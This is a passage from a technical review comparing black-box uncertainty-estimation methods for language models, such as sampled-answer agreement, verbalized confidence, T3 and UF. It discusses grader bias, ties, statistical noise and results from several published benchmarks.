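Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues use tasks where code must pass unit tests or text must satisfy stated constraints. Multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems with a single numerical answer can also be checked this way.

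Comparing a grader's accuracy figures with published ones can expose the worst grading failures. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) graded two small models on TruthfulQA by word overlap with the listed right and wrong answers. This gave an accuracy of about 60%, while published figures for models of that size are below 30%. All four uncertainty methods had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA, close to chance, but between 0.69 and 0.89 on TriviaQA. Someone who looked only at the AUROCs might have blamed the methods instead of the grader.

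### Prompts that change the answers

Agreement methods can all score the same answer, as they do in Wang and Zhang's test. Verbalized methods need their own prompts, and asking the model for its confidence can change its answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 92.4% of the CoQA questions correctly when it reasoned and then gave a number, but 83.2% when it had to choose a hedging phrase. Vashurin and colleagues also used different prompts for verbalized methods than for the others.

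A worse prompt can have a higher AUROC. Suppose that with one prompt, a model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, with an AUROC of 0.70. With a second prompt, it also gets ten of those 90 wrong, and these new errors have the lowest confidence of all its answers. The old errors still have a 70% chance of ranking below a right answer, and the new ones always do, so the AUROC rises to 0.85. But if the model abstains on the ten new errors, 80 of its remaining 90 answers are right, or 89%. With the first prompt, it could answer all 100 questions and get 90% right.

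A fair test can have every method score the same fixed answers. This isolates the quality of the scores but leaves out any benefit a method brings by choosing better answers. Selective accuracy at the same coverage is a better basis for choosing between complete systems because it reflects the quality of both the answers and the scores.

Results also depend on which answers are graded. Lin and colleagues grade all 20 samples, then test uncertainty scores against the samples' average accuracy and confidence scores against each sample separately. Wang and Zhang grade one answer per question. Comparing one method's AUROC from the first setup with another's from the second is therefore a poor way to tell which method is better.

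### Ties and tuning

Many of these methods produce ties, and software can treat them in different ways. In the earlier example, with stated confidences of 90% and 95%, counting each tie as half a success gave an AUROC of 0.54. Counting only pairs where the correct answer had the higher confidence would give 0.21, and counting ties as full successes would give 0.88.

Rejection curves have a less visible version of the problem. When answers have the same score, the sorting program may leave them in their file order. If the file lists right answers first, a method that scores every answer 0.6 would get a PRR of 1. The software can prevent this by shuffling tied answers many times and averaging the results. The problem matters most for methods with few possible scores, such as discrete semantic entropy with five samples.

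Tuning a method on the test questions gives it an unfair advantage. A researcher might try ten variants with different temperatures, prompts or similarity measures and report the best. If all ten are equally good and each result has an independent error of about 2 points, the best will look about 3 points better than it is. This inflation is usually smaller because the variants share most of their errors, but a competing method tested with a single untuned setting doesn't benefit from it at all.

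Lin and colleagues set aside 1,000 separate questions for tuning, and Wang and Zhang set aside 50. A model with 95% accuracy gets only two or three of 50 questions wrong, which gives very little information for fitting a scale from wrong to right.

### How much of a lead is noise

A test with many questions can still give an imprecise AUROC if few of the answers are wrong. To compute AUROC, the software finds the share of right answers that rank above each wrong answer, then averages those shares. With 500 questions and 70% accuracy, the average covers 150 wrong answers, and moving one of them in the ranking changes AUROC by at most 0.7 points out of 100. At 95% accuracy, there are only 25 wrong answers, and moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 4 points.

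For an AUROC of 0.78, a standard approximation puts the standard error at about 2 points in the first case and about 4 in the second, or somewhat more if the scores are spread unfavorably. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so in the second case it would run from roughly 0.70 to 0.86. This is a practical concern because Wang and Zhang use 500 questions per setting, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on CoQA is about 95%.

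Right answers can also be the scarce ones. Mittal and Mittal gave 200 TriviaQA questions to compressed versions of two models with three billion parameters. One model got 12 right and the other five. These are their AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
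| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy is last for Llama and first for Qwen, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts between models, but the evidence is too weak to show this. With only four methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six, and the four scores for Qwen are within 4 points of each other. They acknowledge that no method is statistically distinguishable from the runners-up. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect a ranking from one model to hold for another.

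Standard deviations from repeated experiments can be misleadingly small. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiments ten times, each time setting aside a different 1,000 questions for tuning, and many of their results varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. But most of the test questions were the same in every repetition, so the variation mainly shows how little the choice of tuning questions mattered. It understates how much the results might change with new questions.

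Comparing methods on the same questions makes small differences easier to detect. If a test set contains several questions that the model repeatedly gets wrong with the same answer, all agreement scores do worse, and much of that shared drop cancels when the researcher subtracts one AUROC from another. If two methods' AUROCs each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of their difference is 2.8 points when the methods are tested on separate sets of questions. When they are tested on the same questions and the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 1.3 points.

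A paired bootstrap tests whether one method's lead over another could be due to the choice of questions. It draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, with repetition allowed, and records the first method's AUROC minus the second's on that draw. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences lie above zero, the first method's lead is probably not due to the choice of questions. This is a better test than checking whether the two methods' separate confidence intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when one method beats the other in nearly every draw.

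Averaging over many settings reduces the error further. If the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points in each of 12 independent settings, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points. In Wang and Zhang's averages over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the four best agreement scores are within a quarter of a point of each other, which is too close to rank them even after this much averaging. The 12 settings also come from only three datasets, so if several models answered the same questions, the results are not fully independent.

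Ielanskyi and colleagues summarize many settings with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two methods, and the one with the better result wins. A rating lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that a method will do better in a given setting. Counting only wins and losses keeps one unusual dataset from dominating the summary, but a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points. A method could therefore earn a high rating from many tiny leads that all result from the same biased grader.

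## How the methods ranked in published comparisons

Most papers that introduce an uncertainty score compare it with a few others, and the new score usually performs best. Broad comparisons are better evidence, and four of them cover most of the methods described so far.

The oldest comparison is the LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. Its black-box part tests 18 scores on GPT-4o-mini and the chat versions of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, using questions from CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU. It evaluates the scores by PRR, calculated only down to 50% coverage, which excludes the very low coverage levels where a single confident error has the most effect.

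Wang and Zhang ran the largest recent test, comparing 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. For methods that compare repeated answers, they drew five samples at temperature 1. They used GPT-5.1 to grade the open-ended answers and AUROC as the main measure.

The other two comparisons are narrower. Bouchard and Chauhan tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 1,000 questions from each of six sets, drawing 15 samples per question in addition to the answer being scored. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (Wang, Moktar and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 methods, only four of them black-box, on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. It is useful mainly because people graded some of the answers.

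### Agreement against a single stated confidence

In LM-Polygraph, agreement between samples predicted the quality of open-ended answers better than any confidence the model stated. The table gives PRRs calculated from the benchmark's detailed results and averaged over the three models. "Meaning" marks scores that use an NLI model.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | All three sets, with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
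| EigV (meaning) | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Deg (meaning) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Ecc (meaning) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Lexical similarity (BLEU) | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Several guesses, each with a number | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| One answer with a number | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
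| Reasoning and answer, then a number in a second turn | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Hedging phrase | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

On CoQA and TriviaQA, the worst-performing agreement score in the table beats the best-performing stated confidence score. This order is reversed on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, which is why the gaps in the last column are smaller.

For a model that gets 70% of its answers right, a perfect score would give an average selective accuracy of about 90% between 100% and 50% coverage, 20 points better than abstaining at random. A PRR of 0.39 corresponds to about 8 of those 20 points, 0.35 to about 7, and 0.28 to between 5 and 6. A hospital would therefore gain less than one point of selective accuracy by choosing EigV over lexical similarity, and about two points by choosing EigV over a single stated number.

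Wang and Zhang found the same order with newer models. On open-ended questions, the average AUROC was 72.2% when a model reasoned and then stated one number, compared with 78.2% for Deg.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a cruder kind of self-assessment, in which a model judged an answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, as in BSDetector's self-check. The judge was either the model that had written the answer or a different one. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51 on Gemini's answers, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.88 for discrete semantic entropy.

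That result is weak evidence about stated confidence in general, because a judge with three possible verdicts produces many ties and both models date from 2023. Bouchard and Chauhan expect that newer models or other prompts might do better.

The prompt that asks for a full distribution (VPD) shows how much wording can matter. In Wang and Zhang's test, a single VPD reply had an average AUROC of 77.1%, one point below Deg, which used five samples. VPD beat Deg in half of the 12 combinations of model and open-ended question set and lost in the rest. LM-Polygraph did not include VPD, so its low scores for stated confidence apply only to older prompts and older models.

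### Asking for confidence several times

The four best methods in Wang and Zhang's test on open-ended questions all use stated confidence, and all of them need several replies. These are average AUROCs in percent over the four models:

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 83.1 | **85.8** | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| VPD, asked five times | **84.0** | 84.1 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
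| TopK, asked five times | 82.9 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| DiNCo | 79.8 | 83.4 | **81.7** | 81.7 |
| Reasoning, then a number, asked five times | 82.0 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Deg | 78.3 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| VPD, asked once | 77.1 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| TopK, asked once | 75.1 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning, then a number, asked once | 73.8 | 76.1 | 66.6 | 72.2 |
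| Hedging phrase, asked once | 70.7 | 74.8 | 64.0 | 69.8 |

Repeated VPD scored highest on TriviaQA, SteerConf on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA. DiNCo led by more than two points on CoQA but trailed repeated VPD by four on TriviaQA. SteerConf had the highest mean, by a tenth of a point. It beat repeated VPD in six of the 12 settings and lost in the other six, so the test gives no reason to prefer SteerConf's ranking of answers.

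Repeated VPD was better calibrated than SteerConf. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.6 percentage points, the lowest of all the methods, compared with 16.2 for SteerConf. Much of SteerConf's error came from GPT-5-mini, whose confidence scores were too low.

The leading methods ranked higher without using many more model calls. SteerConf and repeated VPD each need five replies. Deg needs five samples plus the displayed answer, and DiNCo needs five samples plus a reply that lists the candidate answers. With about the same number of calls, asking the model for its confidence with every reply raised the average AUROC by about four points over comparing the answers alone.

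Wang and Zhang don't report selective accuracy at different coverage levels, so the benefit for a system that abstains has to be estimated. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the system answers 70 of the 100. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, about 15 of the answers given would be wrong with a method whose AUROC is 72.2%, about 13 at 78.2%, and about 11 at 82.6%. With random abstention, 21 would be wrong. Real scores have ties and uneven distributions, so the actual numbers could differ from these estimates by more than the methods differ from each other.

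The methods also rated different answers. All 11 agreement scores rated the same answers, generated at low temperature, of which 69.6% were right on average. Repeated VPD and SteerConf chose their own answers, and Repeated VPD's were right 70.5% of the time. Wang and Zhang give SteerConf an average accuracy of 71.6% and suggest that its way of selecting answers may improve them, but the 12 accuracies they list for it average only 69.0%. By that lower average, SteerConf's answers were slightly worse than the ones the agreement scores rated.

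### Comparing meaning against comparing wording

Wang and Zhang used NLI for every agreement score that could be based on either meaning or wording. Their results therefore don't show whether lexical similarity would have done as well. The best evidence on that question comes from earlier studies.

LM-Polygraph allows a direct test because it runs three scores with both kinds of similarity. These are the PRRs averaged over all three models and question sets:

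| Score | Meaning (NLI) | Wording (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| EigV | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Deg | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Ecc | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Comparing answers by meaning with NLI, instead of by word overlap with Jaccard, helped EigV most and Ecc hardly at all. Part of the gap is due to Jaccard in particular, because another overlap measure did better. Lexical similarity with ROUGE-L, which is in effect Deg with a different overlap measure, had a PRR of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for Deg with Jaccard. This closed about half the gap to NLI in this test without using a second model. For GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, ROUGE-L came within 0.01 of the best NLI score.

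In a separate experiment, Vashurin and colleagues used base versions of Mistral and Stable LM, which are not trained to follow instructions, and added the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. This time lexical similarity with ROUGE-L had the highest average PRR of the black-box methods, at 0.44, ahead of Deg with NLI at 0.42. They list it among the five best methods overall, and the other four need token probabilities or internal states.

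ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of answers, had a higher overall average than Deg, which compares their meaning, only because of GSM8K. On those problems, ROUGE-L averaged 0.45 and Deg 0.31. Across the other three question sets, Deg averaged 0.46 and ROUGE-L 0.44. The overall averages therefore don't show that comparing wording is generally better than comparing meaning.

Wang, Moktar and colleagues show how much the grader matters. They graded the same CoQA answers by ROUGE-L and by hand, and also had people grade answers from two other sets. The first, bAbIQA, asks where characters in a short story are, and the answer is one word. The second, ALCUNA, asks about invented creatures, so no model can have learned the facts in training. These are their PRRs for the four black-box scores, three of which use NLI:

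| Score | CoQA, graded by ROUGE-L | CoQA, graded by people | bAbIQA, graded by people | ALCUNA, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| EigV | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Ecc | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

With ROUGE-L as the grader, lexical similarity was narrowly the best of the four methods on CoQA, and Deg was the worst. With human grades, the order was reversed. This is consistent with word-overlap graders favouring word-overlap scores, but people graded only a subsample, so some of the change could be chance.

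On bAbIQA, where the answers are single words, lexical similarity did about as well as the NLI scores. It fell far behind on ALCUNA, but that test differs from selective question answering because the prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know" and the researchers gave that reply the highest quality score. An uncertainty method could therefore do well by assigning low uncertainty to questions the model had already declined, although a system that abstains needs no uncertainty score for a refusal.

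Bouchard and Chauhan compared NLI with exact matching and several measures based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They did not test ROUGE-L or BLEU. The NLI scorers were usually the best of the black-box scorers, but the order of the rest changed with the question set. For example, cosine similarity between embeddings did very well on the science exam questions of AI2-ARC but came near the bottom on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

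Wang and Zhang also conclude that NLI works better than embeddings. Their results support this for the best NLI scores but not for all of them. A plain average of embedding similarities had an AUROC of 76.5%, and SINdex, which clusters the embeddings, had 77.1%. Both scored below Deg but above semantic entropy, which uses NLI and had 76.1%.

### Small differences among the agreement scores

In Wang and Zhang's test, the agreement scores SelfCheckGPT, Deg, kernel language entropy and SNNE nearly tie for the lead, with average AUROCs between 78.0% and 78.3%. EigV follows with 77.6% and Ecc with 77.2%.

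Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, did worse than Deg in 11 of the 12 settings, though its average was only two points lower. Its all-or-nothing clusters, and the ties they produce with only five samples, are a likely cause. LM-Polygraph shows the same order, with a PRR of 0.35 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.37 for Deg.

Counting the clusters while ignoring their sizes did even worse in LM-Polygraph, particularly on CoQA, where its PRR was 0.21 and every other agreement score in the table had at least 0.29. This matches Lin and colleagues' earlier result.

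The order of Deg and EigV is less stable. In LM-Polygraph, EigV had the higher average for all three chat models and Deg for both base models. Deg also won 10 of Wang and Zhang's 12 settings. Since both scores use the same similarity matrix, a user can compute them together and keep whichever works better on graded questions.

Rewording the question brought no clear gain. SPUQ, which asks four reworded versions of the question and checks whether the answers resemble the original answer, had an average AUROC of 77.6%. It measures resemblance with embeddings, so the fairest comparison is with the plain average of embedding similarities, which it beat by one point. Inverse-Entropy compares the pattern of similarities among the reworded questions with the pattern among their answers. Its AUROC of 75.6% was the lowest of the 11 agreement scores, but its ECE after rescaling, 12.0 points, was the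 best among them.

### More elaborate methods

Wang and Zhang also tested methods that examine the model's reasoning or stage a discussion between several copies of it. These are their average AUROCs on open-ended questions, with BSDetector for comparison:

| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CollabCalibration | Five role-playing agents propose answers, and five others discuss them | 78.7 |
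| BSDetector | Combines agreement with a self-check | 77.6 |
| PathWeight | Merges the sampled reasoning into one graph and favors answers that well-supported paths lead to | 76.0 |
| ArgLLMs | Builds a tree of arguments for and against the answer, each with a stated confidence | 72.1 |
| CoT Explanations | Checks how many reasoning steps match between samples | 69.8 |

None of these methods performs nearly as well as asking the model the same question five times and requesting a confidence with each answer. CollabCalibration is the best of them, but it uses ten agents and scores half a point higher than Deg. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with a minority answer may switch to the majority answer during the discussion, which can strengthen a wrong consensus. In ArgLLMs, overconfidence in individual arguments can carry over to the final score.

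CoT Explanations probably fails because it counts two samples as disagreeing when they reach the same correct answer by different steps. PathWeight, which scored six points higher, is less affected by such differences because it adds up the support for each answer across all the samples.

BSDetector combines agreement with a self-check meant to catch errors that agreement misses, but its average AUROC was slightly below Deg's. SteerConf and DiNCo also combine agreement with stated confidence and did much better, so how a method elicits and combines the two signals matters more than whether it uses both. The two specialized methods, T3 and UF, had the highest AUROCs on the multiple-choice questions.

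Fitting the combination to graded answers is the approach that Bouchard and Chauhan recommend. They tuned their weighted ensemble by cross-validation, which keeps the answers used for tuning separate from those used for testing. For one of their measures, they also tuned a threshold for each scorer to get the highest F1, which combines selective accuracy with the share of right answers that the system still shows. It is close to 1 only if both are high. These are the F1 scores for Gemini's answers:

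| Question set | Best black-box scorer | Best black-box F1 | Best judge F1 | Ensemble F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | Non-contradiction | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science, multiple choice) | Semantic entropy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
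| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Non-contradiction | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | Semantic entropy | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

"Non-contradiction" is one minus the average probability that a sample contradicts the answer. Non-contradiction and semantic entropy both use an NLI model, and one of the two was the best black-box scorer on each of the six sets.

Bouchard and Chauhan say that the ensemble typically beats its components, and they repeat this in the abstract of their final version, which a machine learning journal accepted in November 2025. But by F1 score, the ensemble beat the best black-box scorer only on GSM8K, tied with it on two sets and trailed it on three. The ensemble still has a practical advantage because nobody knows in advance which single scorer will be best. However, semantic entropy would have been the right choice on four of the six sets, and using it everywhere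 would have required graded answers only to set the threshold.

Of the four experiments, only this one allows coverage and selective accuracy to be calculated directly. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP problems right. With semantic entropy and the tuned threshold, the system showed 91% of Gemini's correct answers, and 86% of the answers it showed were correct, for a coverage of about 74%. With the best judge, the system would have answered only about half the problems, and 71% of those answers would have been correct, hardly more than without abstention.

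On NQ-Open, Gemini answered 28% of questions correctly. Using semantic entropy to decide when to abstain raised accuracy to 51% on the answers given, at a coverage of about 35%. A stricter setting, which kept only answers that the best black-box scorer gave a confidence of at least 0.6, raised it to 63%. More than a third of those answers were still wrong, which is too many for a hospital. A method can rank answers usefully and still leave many errors when the model gets most questions on the subject wrong.

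### Which orderings recur

The table compares some of these methods in pairs. Each cell gives the first method's result, then the second's, and the last column shows in how many of Wang and Zhang's 12 open-ended settings the first method did better.

| Pair | PRR, three chat models | PRR, two base models | AUROC, four newer models | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg vs. one stated number | 0.37 vs. 0.28 | – | 78.2 vs. 72.2 | 9 |
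| Deg vs. discrete semantic entropy | 0.37 vs. 0.35 | – | 78.2 vs. 76.1 | 11 |
| Several guesses vs. one number | 0.30 vs. 0.28 | – | 74.6 vs. 72.2 | 11 |
| One number vs. hedging phrase | 0.28 vs. 0.17 | – | 72.2 vs. 69.8 | 9 |
| Deg vs. EigV | 0.37 vs. 0.39 | 0.42 vs. 0.39 | 78.2 vs. 77.6 | 10 |
| Deg vs. lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.37 vs. 0.35 | 0.42 vs. 0.44 | – | – |
| Repeated VPD vs. Deg | – | – | 82.5 vs. 78.2 | 10 |
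| SteerConf vs. repeated VPD | – | – | 82.6 vs. 82.5 | 6 |

The first four orderings hold in both LM-Polygraph and Wang and Zhang's test, despite their different models, graders and measures. The advantage of agreement over a single stated confidence score has the broadest support, because Xiong and colleagues also found it, mostly on reasoning tasks. That advantage holds on average, but the stated score beat Deg in three settings, all involving DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5-mini, the two strongest models in Wang and Zhang's test.

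The counts help separate small but consistent differences from luck. If two methods were equally good and the 12 settings were independent, the first method would win at least 11 settings about 0.3% of the time and at least nine about 7% of the time. The settings aren't fully independent, so these percentages overstate the strength of the evidence.

Among current methods, repeated verbalization outperforms agreement scores by the largest margin, but only one study has found this. LM-Polygraph and the two narrower comparisons didn't test it. Xiong and colleagues' related rule gave no average gain on GPT-4, but it doesn't use the stated confidences when all replies agree, so the two results don't conflict. A second large test on other question sets would make the repeated verbalization result much more secure.

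It is still unclear whether comparing sampled answers by meaning or by wording works better for current models. LM-Polygraph's two experiments gave conflicting results, meaning ranked higher when humans graded Llama 2's answers, and the most recent large test didn't include wording. Adding ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, to that test would require no new model calls, since the five sampled answers already exist and Wang and Zhang have released their data.

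## Why the ranking changes with the kind of question

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, agreement between sampled answers beat stated confidence on CoQA and TriviaQA but lost to it on MMLU, where the model picks one of four options. The size of this reversal differs between models, as the MMLU results of Vashurin and colleagues show. The figures are PRRs:

| Score | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B | Stable LM 2 12B |
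|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses, then numbers in a second turn | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning and answer, then a number in a second turn | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| One answer with a number | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| EigV (meaning) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Deg (meaning) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Hedging phrase | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For GPT-4o-mini, all five scores obtained by prompting for a number beat all 11 agreement scores. For Mistral, three of the five do. For Stable LM, the two kinds tie, with the best score of each reaching 0.23.

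Wang and Zhang found a larger reversal with newer models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. These are their average AUROCs in percent, next to the averages for their three open question sets:

| Method | Open questions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | – | 85.8 |
| UF | – | 85.6 |
| TopK, asked five times | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| VPD, asked five times | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| TopK, asked once | 74.6 | 80.0 |
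| SteerConf | 82.6 | 76.5 |
| Reasoning, then a number, asked once | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| PathWeight | 76.0 | 62.9 |
| CoT Explanations | 69.8 | 50.2 |

Semantic entropy, which needs five samples, did worse than every single-reply prompt with all four models. The two methods that compare chains of reasoning fell the most, and CoT Explanations did no better than guessing.

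SteerConf led on open questions, but here a single TopK reply beat it with all four models. Wang and Zhang don't explain the drop. Each of SteerConf's five prompts elicits only one number, so the model never has to compare the options. That can't be the whole reason, because the plain single-number prompt reached 80.9% when Wang and Zhang repeated it five times. Prompting the model to be more or less confident seems to have added more noise than information on these questions.

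### Few options, many ties

Five samples can split over four options in only six ways, with entropies of 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.33. In practice, many questions have an entropy of 0 because all five samples agree. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 questions right, and its five samples agree completely on 65 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. If entropy doesn't help separate right from wrong answers among the other 23 questions, the AUROC is about 0.68. The 77 unanimous questions tie, so no threshold can separate the 12 errors among them from the 65 right answers.

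A short list of options also makes wrong answers agree more often. A model that invents a year for an obscure treaty can choose among hundreds, so two samples rarely match by chance. With four options, two random guesses match a quarter of the time. Most models don't guess evenly, which raises agreement further. If a model picks the same wrong option 80% of the time, five samples will all match about a third of the time.

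Arana and colleagues return the majority answer, which may be right even when the samples split three to two. They suggest this is one reason the entropy of the extracted answers had an AUROC of only 0.656 on MMLU, compared with 0.963 on prompts such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array with exactly 3 items". They tested only 50 MMLU questions with four models, so the MMLU figure is uncertain.

Choosing a different agreement score helps little on multiple-choice questions. When every answer is a single letter, two answers either match or don't, so the scores can only reflect how the answers are divided among the letters. For GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, eight of the 11 agreement scores had the same PRR, 0.29.

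A prompt that makes the model weigh several options can separate questions that get the same confidence score from sampling. For example, a model might choose option B in every sample for two questions but, when prompted to weigh the options, give B 95% and C 2% on the first question, and B 55% and C 40% on the second.

### How T3 and UF use the options

T3, short for "Think twice before trusting", makes the model argue for each option before it judges any of them. If the nurse's question about the painkiller came with the options 4, 6, 8 and 12 hours, the software would proceed as follows:

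1. It asks the model to explain why 4 hours might be the right interval, then does the same for 6, 8 and 12.
2. It puts the question and all four explanations into one new prompt.
3. It asks for several answers with a probability for each, as in TopK, and uses the probability of the chosen answer as its confidence.

With T3, a model that would otherwise have stated 95% confidence in its first idea also writes out the case for the other options. But it may write a persuasive case for a wrong option. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 78% of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt and 66% with T3. Wang and Zhang suggest that the extra explanations interfered with its final choice.

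UF combines the uncertainty of the question with the model's loyalty to an option, which its developers call fidelity:

1. The software asks the question several times. The entropy of the chosen options gives the question's uncertainty, $U_Q$.
2. It takes an option that the model chose, replaces its text with "all other options are wrong", and asks again. A model that really favors the option should pick the replacement.
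3. If the model moves to another option, the software replaces that one in the same way, and continues until the model stays with its choice. The options it has visited form a chain.
4. Within a chain, each option's fidelity is its position divided by the sum of all positions, so the option where the model settles gets the largest share.
5. The software averages the fidelities over the chains, weighting each chain by how often the samples chose its first option.

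The confidence in option $a$ is then

$$C(x, a) = (1 - U_Q(x)) \cdot F(a),$$

where $F(a)$ is the average fidelity. Suppose four of five samples choose 6 hours and one chooses 8. Starting from 6 hours, the model stays there, so that chain has one member with a fidelity of 1. Starting from 8 hours, it moves to 6 and stays, which gives 8 hours a fidelity of 1/3 and 6 hours 2/3. The average for 6 hours is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.93. Dividing the entropy of 0.50 by its maximum, $\log 4$, gives a $U_Q$ of 0.36, and the confidence in 6 hours is 0.64 × 0.93, or about 0.60.

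UF can also assign different confidence scores to answers that all the samples agree on. If all five samples choose 6 hours and the model keeps that answer when the text changes, the confidence is 1. If it switches to 8 hours as soon as the text changes, the confidence in 6 hours is 0.33.

T3 and UF lead repeated TopK by a point or less, which is too little to rank them on 500 questions and four models. On average, 73.5% of T3's answers were right, compared with 76.6% of UF's and 79.6% of SteerConf's. If confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, a system that answers 80% of the questions would get about 87% of those right with UF, 86% with SteerConf or repeated TopK, and 85% with T3. SteerConf's poor ranking of answers therefore does little harm at high coverage, because fewer of its answers are wrong to begin with.

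### Answer format and question content

TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample whether or not it sees answer options. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 these questions without options, stated confidence also did much better than agreement between samples. So some of the reversal in Wang and Zhang's test probably comes from the questions' content rather than their format.

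MMLU is better evidence about format because its questions do not target misconceptions, and the reversal there was smaller and less consistent. Bouchard and Chauhan found the opposite order on two multiple-choice sets, although their judge could give only three verdicts and so could not weigh the options. None of these comparisons gave the same models the same questions with and without the options, which would be necessary to separate the effect of format from that of content.

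Changing the answer options can change how uncertain a model appears. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) altered medical exam questions either by adding an option to abstain or by having GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed for the answer. For most models, the extra option raised uncertainty more than the missing details did. They used token probabilities to build a set of options that includes the right answer 90% of the time, and measured uncertainty as the size of that set. Adding an option allows a larger set, which may explain part of the effect. Even so, if a model's uncertainty barely changes when a key symptom is removed, it is a poor guide to whether the question contains enough information.

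### Longer answers

Longer answers leave more room for paraphrase, so comparing meaning should gain on comparing wording. Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length and calculated PRRs for each group. The table compares Deg, using an NLI model, with lexical similarity, using ROUGE-L:

| Output length in characters | Deg (meaning) | ROUGE-L (wording) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
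| 7–24 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 25–85 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 86–138 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

For answers of one or two characters, the scores are equal, as expected, because both measures can detect whether two option letters match. For answers of 25 characters or more, Deg leads by five to seven points out of 100.

However, the table is weaker evidence about question answering than it looks, because many of the longer outputs are translations and news summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade was below 0.1 for summaries and above 0.8 for translations, so a score can get a high PRR in a mixed group just by assigning more uncertainty to summaries than to translations. This probably happened, since Deg reaches 0.78 in the mixed group but, with the same grader, never exceeds 0.31 on the summaries or on either set of translations alone.

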